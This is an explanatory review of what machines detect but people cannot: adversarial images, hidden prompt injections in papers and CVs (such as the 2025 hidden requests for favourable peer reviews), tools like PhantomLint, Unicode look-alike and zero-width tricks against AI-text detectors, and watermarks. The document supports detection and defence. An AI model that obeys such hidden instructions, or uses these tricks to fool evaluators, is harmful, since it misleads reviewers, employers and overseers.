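In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 people. They told most participants that a machine had given surprising labels to some pictures and asked them to guess the labels. In the first experiment, the pictures were 48 abstract patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". People chose the machine's label over one taken at random from another picture 74% of the time. Most participants also did better than chance on altered handwritten digits, on photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and on patterns that looked like television static. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reasonably good guide to a machine's mistakes.

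Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was much weaker than it seemed, partly because of how it was measured. In the experiments that offered all 48 labels at once, Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance. But a person needed only two matches in 48 attempts to count, and half of those with a single match counted too. By that standard, about 45% of people would appear to agree with the machine if everyone guessed at random. The average person matched the machine's label on about 10% of the pictures, well above the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 participants matched it on as many as half.

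Another objection was that the wrong answers may have been too easy to rule out. The classifier had labelled one pattern, a bright orange curve, "volcano". People choosing between "volcano" and random alternatives may pick "volcano" simply because volcanoes are orange. Dujmović and colleagues therefore tested ten of the patterns with alternatives that shared the same obvious features. For the orange curve, these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

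| Test | Average agreement with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone: machine's label against a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone: machine's first choice against its second | 61.6% | 50% |
| Dujmović and colleagues: four labels, three of them random | 49.8% | 25% |
| Dujmović and colleagues: four labels with similar visible features | 28.5% | 25% |

The classifier was more than 99% confident in its label for each of these patterns, out of 1,000 possible labels. Agreement between people and the classifier also depended on which pictures were used. When Dujmović and colleagues used the pattern that people thought least like each category, agreement fell below chance, although the classifier was just as confident. When they used static-like patterns they had made themselves, agreement was at chance, and people did not reliably recognise any of them.

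Both sides accept that people can often do better than chance when the alternatives are random. They disagree about whether this shows that people and machines recognise objects in similar ways, or only that people can use a colour or a curve to rule out bad answers. The drop from 49.8% to 28.5% is good evidence for the second view.

Neither paper shows that people can decipher the tiny changes that concern an overseer most. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could decipher them in a well-known example, where minute changes to every pixel make a classifier label a picture of a panda a gibbon. They attributed this to the limits of the human eye, which would make it a difference of sensitivity. Dujmović and colleagues thought eyesight could not be the main explanation for adversarial images in general, because models often rely on features that people can see but ignore, which would be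 a difference of weight.

### Would people rate the picture differently?

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define imperceptibility in terms of ratings. If R(x) is a person's rating of how modified a picture x looks, and x′ is the altered version, a change is imperceptible when

| E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)] | ≤ Δ

where E is an average and Δ is a tolerance chosen in advance, like the margin in an equivalence test. Fazlija and colleagues set it at 0.2 points and applied this standard to six methods that have no limit on pixel values, three of which change colours and three of which use image generators. With 346 participants, all six methods failed.

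This rating is still close to detection, because it concerns how modified a picture looks. If an automated evaluator scores pictures for quality, overseers need to know whether people think the altered picture is better or worse. Experiments on image perturbations rarely test this. Veerabadran and colleagues come closest, since their participants could still name what the altered pictures showed, but a picture can lose some quality and still be recognizable. An overseer would have to collect quality ratings for both versions to know whether a change deserves a higher score.

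### Distance measures as substitutes for people

Testing people is slow, so many papers report a computed distance between the two pictures instead. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two pictures for brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

In each window, μ is the average brightness, σ² is the variance, σ₁₂ is the covariance between the two pictures, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and a score of 1 means the pictures are identical.

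Suppose a change moves every pixel value up or down by 8 levels at random. In a window of sky with no variance in the original, SSIM falls to about 0.48 with the usual constants. In a window of grass with a standard deviation of 50 levels, it stays at about 0.99. SSIM therefore accounts for how detail hides changes, while a limit on pixel values does not.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both pictures through a neural network trained to recognise objects and measures how much the network's internal values differ. Its developers tuned it to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. A score of 0 means no difference.

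Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, used both measures to compare a perturbation of up to 8/255 with two harmless operations: saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG, and cropping it by two pixels before resizing it.

| Change | LPIPS (0 = identical) | SSIM (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
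| Perturbation of up to 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

By LPIPS, the perturbation was about as large a change as the crop and roughly ten times as large as the JPEG compression. By SSIM, the crop was a much larger change than the perturbation, probably because it shifts the whole picture slightly, so the windows that SSIM compares no longer line up. A person would be unlikely to notice the shift without seeing the original, but might notice grain from the perturbation in a plain sky. The crop and the perturbation can therefore have similar LPIPS scores even though one is easier to see.

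The pictures also vary widely around these averages, with LPIPS reaching 0.385 for one of them. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that some of the changes are visible on close inspection, and they make "no claim of invisibility". They are right to be cautious, since people in the bird survey detected most changes of this size. Sen and colleagues also found that neither SSIM nor a distance computed inside a neural network fitted the thresholds people had set. Researchers can use these measures to help decide which pictures to show people, but not to establish that people will see no difference.

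### What a claim of invisibility must state

How visible a change is depends partly on the viewer, because people differ in eyesight, training and what they expect to find. Fazlija and colleagues required participants to pass a colour-vision test, because colour-blind people would overlook many of the changes. Practice can also help. Zhou and Firestone's participants got better at matching static-like patterns to labels as they went along.

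A change smaller than one brightness level may never reach the screen, in which case people can't see it however good their eyesight, but a model that receives the exact values can still respond to it. Zooming in or using a larger screen may also reveal a change that is hard to see on a phone.

**The viewing time.** A result from a 63-millisecond display does not apply to an overseer who can study a picture for a minute.

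A study may show people the altered picture alone, beside the original, or beside a picture with random noise of the same size as the change. Overseers often don't have the original, so a side-by-side test can overstate what they would notice. The protocol in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes the random-noise comparison and never shows a participant the same picture at two strengths of alteration.

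Reporting the error rate requires both hits and false alarms for a yes/no test, and the percentage correct for a forced-choice test. Either result also needs the number of trials and a margin of error.

A complete claim, with invented figures, might read: "200 adults with normal colour vision saw each altered picture beside the original on a laptop, with no time limit, and picked the altered one in 51% of 2,400 trials (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%)." Even this result would show only that people could hardly detect the change. The change could still influence their other judgements, and the study would be too small to detect an influence as slight as the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues measured.

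## What can a document show a model but not its reader, and how can it be found?

A document can contain text that a model reads but a person cannot see, such as a white sentence that a job applicant hides in the margin of a CV. In the experiments on altered pictures, by contrast, the changes mostly appeared on people's screens, and the researchers tested whether people noticed them. Careful reading does not reveal hidden text, but an overseer can find it by comparing the text in the file with the page as displayed.

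### Why the file and the page differ

A PDF contains drawing instructions that specify the characters, font, size, colour and position of each piece of text. A PDF viewer follows these instructions to draw the page, while a text extractor collects the characters and discards nearly everything else. The extracted text usually matches the displayed page, but the format does not require it to. Web pages have the same weakness, because a browser displays only part of the code it receives.

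The best-known mismatch is text that the page does not display, or displays illegibly. Other mismatches involve single characters, such as the Cyrillic "e", which looks like the Latin one. Zero-width characters take up no space, so a word containing one looks normal, but a program receives an extra character.

Extraction programs can also extract different text from the same document. Murray, who built the detection tool PhantomLint, found that ChatGPT could read some hidden text that a popular extraction program skipped. An overseer who wants to know what an evaluator received should save the evaluator's actual input, because extracting the text again with another program may give a different result.

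A mismatch can arise without any intent to deceive. A scanned document is a series of pictures, so people can't search its text or have a screen reader read it aloud. W3C's *Performing OCR on a scanned PDF document to provide actual text* describes the usual remedy, optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text. The recognised text then sits invisibly in the file. According to the PDF Association's *G2_06 ActualText provides correct extractable characters in place of OCR errors*, this invisible text is a prerequisite for making a scan machine-readable, although it may not match the page where the OCR made mistakes. A tool that flagged all invisible text would therefore flag many ordinary scans.

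### The hidden requests of July 2025

Some researchers now use language models to review papers submitted to conferences. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (1 July 2025) reported that 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden requests for favourable reviews. The requests were one to three sentences long, in white or extremely small type. The papers, mostly in computer science, had lead authors at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea.

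Nature followed with its own count in a news report, *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* (Gibney, 2025). It found 18 such papers, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. That is many more institutions than Nikkei Asia found, probably because Nikkei Asia counted only those of lead authors. The practice may have started with a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested hiding "extra guidance" for models that write harsh reviews.

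Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 papers and sorted the requests by content. Ten papers asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The remaining three outlined the whole review, with four strengths to praise and a few minor, easily fixed weaknesses. Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers, but the searches looked for known phrases and would have missed requests worded differently.

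It is unclear whether any of these requests changed a decision. In Lin's test, the requests had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. Lin also cites earlier research in which hidden text raised the average score in model-written reviews from 5.34 to 7.99. The effect probably depends on the model and on what the reviewer asks it to do.

A co-author at KAIST called the hidden request inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A co-author at Waseda defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so on this view the hidden text affects only people who are already breaking the rules. Timothée Poisot, a biologist who had received a review obviously written by a model, told the Register that such reviewers were not playing fairly.

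Lin replies that a genuine trap would not benefit the person who sets it. To catch reviewers using AI, an author could ask the model to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without improving the author's chances. All 18 papers instead contained hidden requests for praise. An author who hides such a request gets a better review unless someone notices it, and can then claim it was a test.

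This is a good answer to the 18 cases that Lin examined, but it does not apply to every hidden message. Murray found a paper whose hidden text asked any model reviewing it to include a particular phrase, so that the authors could tell that a reviewer had used one. ICML's *Publication Ethics* drew the same distinction in July 2025. It classed hidden requests for favourable reviews as scientific misconduct, even though reviewers were forbidden to use language models, and compared them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to accept one. It allowed hidden text meant only to detect the use of a model. (The organisers of one large conference have since put such text into papers themselves, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.)

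ICML learned of the problem only after choosing its papers. A preliminary investigation found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. The organisers reported these papers to the conference's oversight committee but did not reject them, because the conference was about a week away and authors had probably booked their travel. The later rules in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* are stricter. They forbid authors to insert text meant to manipulate language models, and the organisers may reject every submission by any author of an offending paper, even if some co-authors knew nothing about the text.

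Murray's collection shows that the practice extended beyond peer review. It includes 113 files with hidden instructions to language models: 65 CVs, 42 preprints, three blog posts, two theses and one book chapter. In almost all of the CVs, the instruction was to recommend the candidate. An instruction in one thesis was to replace every word with "cheater", apparently to spoil automated summaries. Murray found most of these files by searching Google for phrases that such instructions often contain, so the collection doesn't show how common the practice is.

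### Comparing the file with the page

A program that looks only for suspicious wording cannot find hidden instructions reliably, because it cannot tell whether the words are hidden. Murray's own paper prints many examples of such instructions in plain view, and a text filter would probably flag all of them. PhantomLint therefore combines a search for suspicious wording with a test of whether the words are visible. It has four steps:

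1. It divides the document's text into blocks and compares short stretches of each block with ten typical phrases, such as a request for a positive review. A language model measures similarity in meaning, so the wording does not have to match exactly.
2. When a block contains something suspicious, it finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies and renders that area as an image.
3. It runs OCR on the image to recover the words that the page displays.
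4. It compares the block's text with the OCR result and reports words that are both suspicious and missing from the image.

If S is the set of suspicious words in a block, and Δ is the set of words in the file's text that the OCR did not find, the tool reports

S ∩ Δ

which means the words that belong to both sets.

Suppose one block of a CV contains the text "Managed a budget of two million. This candidate is well qualified." The second sentence resembles a phrase on the list, so it is in S. If the OCR reads only the first sentence, the second is also in Δ, and the tool reports it. If the page displays both sentences and the OCR reads them correctly, Δ is empty and the tool reports nothing. If the page displays both but the OCR misreads "budget", that word is in Δ but not in S, so the tool still reports nothing.

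The method does not depend on how someone hid the text, since it tests only whether the words appear on the page. The rendered area has to be small because the method compares words. If the tool rendered the whole page, a visible quotation elsewhere could contain the same words as the hidden instruction, and Δ would be empty.

However, OCR is an imperfect substitute for a person's eyes. The OCR program in PhantomLint could read near-white text on a white background when the two colours differed by just one brightness level out of 255. A person would see a blank space, but the tool would classify the words as visible. Murray therefore blurred low-contrast areas of the image before running the OCR. Too little blur lets the OCR read text that people miss, while too much makes it miss text they can read. The right amount depends on the screen and the reader's eyesight, so anyone who relies on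 such a tool should test its settings with people.

Murray evaluated PhantomLint on 3,402 documents:

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test files made with nine kinds of hidden text | 26 | Found the hidden text in all 26 |
| Papers accepted for ICML 2025 | 3,257 | 3 false alarms |
| Real documents with hidden instructions | 113 | Found an instruction in all 113 |
| Real documents with visible instructions | 6 | No false alarms |

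OCR errors caused all three false alarms. In two papers the OCR failed on letters outside the English alphabet, and in the third it could not read text deliberately set in a very small font.

The perfect score on the 113 real documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murray found most of them by searching for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on the tool's list of suspicious phrases. The result shows that PhantomLint recognises familiar requests when they are hidden, but gives no estimate of how often it would miss unfamiliar ones. The ICML organisers had found hidden requests among the accepted papers, but the tool found none in the versions online. The authors may have removed the requests by then, or the tool may have missed them.

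Checking an ICML paper took an average of 68 seconds on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, one laptop would need about 20 days to check 25,000 papers, but the work is easy to divide among several machines.

### How many alarms are real?

Three false alarms in 3,257 papers is a rate of about 0.092%. How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on how common hidden instructions are.

Suppose an organisation checks 25,000 files, of which 25 contain hidden instructions, and the tool finds all 25. The other 24,975 files are innocent, and 0.092% of them is about 23. The organisation therefore receives about 48 alarms, and only 52% of them are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

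r × p / ( r × p + f × (1 − p) )

where p is the share of files with hidden instructions, r is the share of those that the tool finds, and f is the rate of false alarms among the rest. Here p is 0.001, r is 1 and f is 0.00092.

The next table keeps everything the same except the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.092% | 23 | 25 | 52% |
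| 1% | 250 | 25 | 9% |
| 5% | 1,249 | 25 | 2% |

A tool that correctly clears 99% of innocent files would still be wrong in ten out of eleven alarms. PhantomLint's false-alarm rate is itself uncertain because it is based on only three errors. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.02% to 0.27%, or 5 to 67 false alarms in this example. The rate may also be higher for other kinds of document, such as poor scans or papers in other languages.

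Whether 23 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the organisation handles flagged files. A person who opens a flagged file can quickly see whether the highlighted words are on the page, and checking all 48 is a small job for a collection of this size. But if the organisation automatically rejects every flagged file, nearly half of the people it rejects will have done nothing wrong.

### What flattening destroys

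PhantomLint needs the original document, but many systems *flatten* a PDF into plain text before any safety filter examines it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) argue in *CrackedPDFs* that this destroys the best evidence. Flattening discards the colours, sizes, positions and drawing settings that distinguish a sentence placed off the page from one in the middle of a paragraph. The filter can then judge only the words, and a hidden instruction does not have to look alarming. In a flattened CV, a hidden "This candidate is well qualified" could pass for an ordinary line from a reference.

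Thienpreecha and Subramanian built a collection of 29,322 PDFs to measure what a detector can learn from the original files. They started with 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and course notes, that a program had generated from 14 templates. A third of the final collection contains a hidden instruction, and the rest is harmless.

Because a program made every file, a detector might learn to recognise traces of that process instead of the hidden instruction. To address this risk, the researchers paired each of the 973 test files containing a hidden instruction with a control, a harmless variant of the same base document. They also kept all versions of each document together in either the training set or the test set, so a detector could not succeed by remembering a document from training.

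The table gives each detector's F1 score on 2,919 test files. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of hidden instructions the detector finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a filter from Meta, given extracted text only | 0.390 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| File structure only, logistic regression | 0.502 |
| File structure only, decision trees | 0.651 |
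| File structure and extracted text combined | 0.960 |
| Extracted text only, trained on this collection | 1.000 |

PromptGuard found only a quarter of the hidden instructions. The combined detector found 971 of the 973 and raised 78 false alarms.

The text-only detector in the last row scored perfectly without any information about the page, but it had at least partly learned to find the researchers' own labels. Thienpreecha and Subramanian had put a fixed marker around every hidden instruction to confirm that it was in the file, and these markers were among the words to which the detector gave most weight. No real document would contain the markers, so they do not count the score as evidence, though it would otherwise seem to disprove the argument about flattening. They removed the markers from the text before training the combined detector.

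Retraining on randomly shuffled labels is a more common check, but it would not have exposed this. When the researchers also did this with several detectors, the combined detector fell to chance. This shows that the true labels were related to the files, but so were the markers. To discover that a detector relies on the wrong feature, someone has to look at which features it uses, or remove the suspicious ones and test it again.

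In the paired test, which left out the unmodified originals, the combined detector classified about 95.9% of the 1,946 files correctly. Two of the roughly 80 errors were missed instructions, so almost all of the 78 false alarms must have been among the matched controls. The false-alarm rate was therefore about 8% for controls and close to zero for the originals. In practice, the rate would depend on how many innocent files resemble the controls.

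The detector scored the file with the instruction higher than its control in all 973 pairs. But an overseer with one suspicious file and no matching clean version can't make that comparison, so the 8% figure is more relevant.

Both detectors that used only file structure did badly, which suggests that unusual structure is not enough to identify an instruction. PhantomLint's design reflects this by requiring the words to be both suspicious and hidden. Neither signal may be enough when the method of hiding is new. In one test, Thienpreecha and Subramanian excluded all instructions spelled out in acrostics from training. The combined detector then ranked the right file higher in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. They do not claim that their results extend to scanned documents, real-world PDFs or people who adapt to the detector.

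### Cleaning up characters

Comparing a page with its file works less well for look-alike letters and zero-width characters, because the page displays the words correctly. Only the code points, the numbers that identify characters in a file, are unusual. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) gives the example of a short sentence with emoji and look-alike letters. A person would count eight items, but one text-analysis program counted nine and two others counted 13.

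The usual remedy is normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before an evaluator scores it. Suppose the word "score" arrives as six code points, one of them an invisible zero-width character and another a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one. Normalisation can remove the invisible character and use a table of look-alikes to replace the Cyrillic letter, so that the evaluator receives the ordinary word. Unicode, the standard that assigns code points, defines a normalisation procedure called NFKC, which converts variants such as full-width letters to their plain forms. NFKC does not convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones, because they are different letters, so the table is still necessary.

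*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) measured how cleaning affects nine detectors of AI-written text. These automated evaluators can harm people directly, for example when a university uses one to accuse a student of cheating. Earlier studies had usually altered only the machine-written texts and compared them with unaltered human writing. But people's writing also passes through grammar checkers and formatting tools, so Shill and Nandi made the same alterations to both. They set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 1% of unaltered human texts.

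One of the detectors measures how predictable the text is to a language model, and treats predictable text as machine-written. After the researchers inserted zero-width characters into the human texts, leaving the words on the page unchanged, it flagged 98.5% of those texts as machine-written. After cleaning, it flagged 1.0% at the same threshold. Cleaning restored the original text exactly in 97% of cases.

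The one-sided test had concealed this problem. The researchers measured the chance that the detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human text, where 0.5 is guessing. The detector scored 0.752 on unaltered texts. When the researchers inserted characters only into the machine-written texts, the score rose to 0.996, but when they inserted them into both, it fell to 0.576. The detector was mostly responding to the inserted characters, which coincided with the right answer in the one-sided test, like the markers in CrackedPDFs.

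Shill and Nandi tried another detection method with two underlying language models. The stronger model was more accurate on unaltered text, but it flagged 99.9% of human texts with zero-width characters, while the weaker one flagged 2%.

A longer table of look-alikes reverses more substitutions but also changes more text that nobody has tampered with. Shill and Nandi's own table has 47 entries, nearly all of them Cyrillic or Greek letters. Unicode publishes a list with 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters. On one of the two text collections, the Unicode list reversed 98.0% of the substitutions and the short table 61.8%. On the other, the Unicode list changed 15.3% of the unaltered documents, compared with 2.8% for the short table. It increased false accusations for four of the nine detectors, while the short table did so for none. One reason is that the Unicode list merges characters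 that readers can often tell apart, so a look-alike capital "I" may become a small "l".

Removing every zero-width character can also break emoji. Di Cristofaro explains that many emoji are sequences held together by a zero-width joiner. The face with spiral eyes, for example, consists of a face with crossed-out eyes, a joiner and a dizzy symbol. Without the joiner, a reader would see two separate pictures.

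Cleaning also doesn't help when someone has changed the words themselves, since the new words are ordinary text. Like flattening, it removes evidence. Once the program has replaced the characters, the score may be right, but nobody can tell that the text arrived with hidden characters. An overseer who may need to investigate later should keep the original and record what the cleaning changed.

### Cleaning when scoring and cleaning before training

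Cleaning an evaluator's training data too would let it learn from the same kind of text that it will score. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *DeBERTa-ConPara* by training versions of a detector of AI-written text on raw or cleaned data and scoring test documents with or without cleaning. The table shows the share of machine-written texts that each version caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts. The test set contained both ordinary and altered documents.

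| Training data | Test documents not cleaned | Test documents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | 79.5% | 94.5% |
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |

Cleaning the test documents helped with either kind of training, but cleaning the training data made the detector worse. The training data included several altered versions of each document. Cleaning turned many of these back into the original, and deduplication then deleted them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 unique texts remained, a loss of 35.4%. The detector therefore never trained on the altered text it could have learned from.

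The detector trained on cleaned data and tested on uncleaned documents did by far the worst, catching 11.05% of machine-written texts with look-alike letters and 1.12% of those with zero-width characters. Training on raw data raised these figures to 85.78% and 73.80%, and cleaning the test documents as well raised both to 96.98%. On two collections without such characters, cleaning the test documents made practically no difference.

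Repeated training runs of one version differed by more than ten percentage points, so the gap between 94.5% and 96.6% could be chance. The drop to 79.5% is harder to attribute to chance, because a second set of versions with a slightly different design showed the same pattern. Developers can therefore add cleaning to an existing evaluator without retraining it, but they should keep the altered examples in its training data.

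### The cost to other scripts

These experiments used English text, where a Cyrillic letter in the middle of a word is almost certainly out of place. In Russian text, cleaning would damage correctly spelled words. Shill and Nandi's table contains all three letters of the Russian word "сор" (litter), so cleaning would turn the word into the English "cop". Other Russian words would become a mix of Cyrillic and Latin letters. An evaluator would then score the altered text instead of what the writer wrote.

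Mady and colleagues' cleaning goes further by removing accents, so the French words "pêche" (fishing or peach) and "péché" (sin) both become "peche". It also removes every invisible formatting character, including one that standard Persian spelling uses to keep neighbouring letters from joining. Mady and colleagues limit their claims to English and leave open whether the method works for non-Latin scripts.

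Di Cristofaro links these difficulties to a wider "English bias" in text-processing tools, which makes them less reliable for writers in other scripts. There is a trace of this bias in PhantomLint, where letters from outside the English alphabet caused two of the three false alarms on ICML papers. The average error rate can therefore be low even when the rate for people who write in other languages is much higher, so an organisation that receives documents in several languages should measure false alarms separately for each.

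A more cautious pipeline would replace look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. This would leave "сор" unchanged in a Russian text, but it would catch fewer substitutions in an English one. A pipeline could also flag mixed-alphabet words for a person to check instead of changing them, which would preserve the writer's text and any evidence of substitution.

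## How do hidden watermarks let machines read a mark that people cannot?

Hidden text and look-alike letters usually cause trouble for overseers, but people also deliberately create features that machines can detect and humans cannot. A watermark lets a program tell where a text or picture came from without affecting what people read or look at. The mark can be in the choice of words, the pixels, the character codes, or an instruction that only a language model receives. Most detectors rely on a secret, such as a key, that the reader doesn't have. A person with the key could check some of these marks by hand, but slowly.

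### Marking the choice of words

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. The method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) adjusts the scores before the draw. It uses the preceding tokens to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logit of every green token, so green tokens appear more often than they otherwise would. The lists change from step to step, so a token that is green in one sentence may be red in the next.

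The boost matters only when several tokens are plausible. With δ = 2, it multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If green and red tokens were equally likely before, the chance of a green one rises from 50% to 88%. But if a single red token had a probability of 99.9%, the boost lowers that only to about 99.3%. A list of prime numbers can therefore carry almost no watermark, because each token is nearly determined by the ones before it.

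The detector doesn't need the language model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If the text has T tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, and g is the number of green tokens in the text, the detector calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens above the average for unmarked text, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by chance. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half of the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. Unmarked text would have about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. If the detector flags everything above z = 4, it wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

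Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. With the same 65% share of green tokens, a 50-token text would score only about 2.1. A reader without the lists can't notice the surplus at any length, because nothing in the words themselves distinguishes green tokens from the rest.

### Marking the random draw

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind system that changes only how the software picks each token, not how the model is trained. According to Nature Asia, it has two settings, one that makes the watermark easier to detect but slightly reduces the text's quality, and another that preserves the quality.

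An older and simpler scheme, the Gumbel watermark, shows how a draw can carry a mark without changing the probabilities. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, set out the mathematics. Suppose the next word is "big" with probability 0.6 or "large" with probability 0.4. A key and the preceding words give each candidate a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the candidate with the highest value of

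r^(1/p)

where p is the candidate's probability. If r is 0.5 for "big" and 0.9 for "large", the values are about 0.31 and 0.77, so the software writes "large". Over many keys it writes "big" 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark. But the words it picks tend to have a high r. The detector works out r for each word in the text and adds up log(1/(1 − r)), which averages 1 per word in unmarked text and more in marked text. One drawback is that the same prompt and key always produce the same answer.

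Google DeepMind tested its SynthID-Text watermark on users of its Gemini chatbots. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the researchers analysed about 20 million responses, some watermarked and some not, and compared how often users gave each kind a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that the watermark preserved the quality of the text.

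The size of the test makes this good evidence that users don't rate marked text differently. But users were not looking for the mark and had no unmarked version to compare, so the test doesn't show whether they could detect it if they tried. Goedecke tested this with an informal quiz in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*. Each question came with three answers from the same model, one marked with SynthID-Text, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Readers could not pick out the marked answer.

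### Marks in pixels and characters

Google DeepMind (2024) also uses SynthID for other types of content, such as video. A picture can carry a hidden mark because it contains so many values. In an invented example, a key randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each of the 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and the software raises or lowers each value by one brightness level accordingly. The detector multiplies each value's distance from the average by the key's +1 or −1 and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative results mostly cancel. If the values have a standard deviation of 50 levels, the total is typically within about 19,400 of zero. The mark adds 150,528 to the total, nearly eight times that amount. People almost always missed changes of one level in Redgrave and Czajka's survey, but a program can easily find this mark because many small changes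 add up to a large total, as they do when they fool a classifier.

Other watermarks alter finished text by replacing letters with look-alikes or inserting invisible characters. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much hidden information such marks can carry in 40 language varieties and 24 scripts. A character with k interchangeable forms can carry log₂ k bits, so a letter with three look-alikes, and therefore four forms, can carry two bits. A language's capacity is the average number of bits per character, weighted by how often each character occurs, plus the bits added by invisible characters between them.

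English text can carry 7.09 bits of hidden data per character, 3.3 times as much as Khmer, which can carry 2.14. A language's script accounts for 96% of the variation in capacity between languages. Unicode contains many variants of Latin letters, such as full-width and mathematical ones, but hardly any for the scripts of South and South-East Asia. Among the 11 languages in Latin script, those with fewer digital resources had no less capacity than the others.

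Copying and pasting can widen the gap, because some programs strip out invisible characters. After this stripping, Nemecek and colleagues found that a detector needs about two characters of English or Persian, but 93 of Lao, to catch 95% of marked passages while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. These are best-case figures, since the detector could compare the text with the original. Thorough cleaning, the kind that protects an evaluator from look-alikes, erased the mark in every language. Nemecek and colleagues did not test whether people notice the substitutions, which depends on the font.

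### The hidden instructions at ICML 2026

In 2025 some authors hid requests for praise in papers submitted to ICML. In 2026 the organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers to catch reviewers who used language models against the rules.

ICML reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned language models. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban. ICML also made reviewers confirm that they had followed their policy and understood that breaking it could get their own papers rejected.

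The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submission. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible on the page, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the paper to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would submit a review containing the two phrases. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

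Among reviewers under the ban, the organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people. A person checked every flag, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was only mentioning it. Of these reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who had to review other papers because they had submitted their own. ICML rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of their reviews.

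The hidden instructions caught only a small part of the actual use. They flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed reviewers in July 2026, after the reviewing had ended, and left out those whom ICML had caught. Of the respondents who had worked under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model. Agarwal and colleagues had expected this gap, since the method catches only people who give the model the PDF and keep its wording. A missing flag is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer didn't use a language model.

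The same check flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy. ICML took no action on these. A flag there was weaker evidence that a model had written the review, because a model could have added the phrases while polishing it.

### How likely was a false flag?

ICML avoided ordinary detectors of AI-written text. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation on 50,156 reviews in which five such detectors often classified a person's review as machine-written if a model had polished it. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe another problem with relying on how people usually write in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, the source of the method ICML adapted. A phrase that is rare in past reviews may be common in one reviewer's writing, and that reviewer would then face the same false accusation every year.

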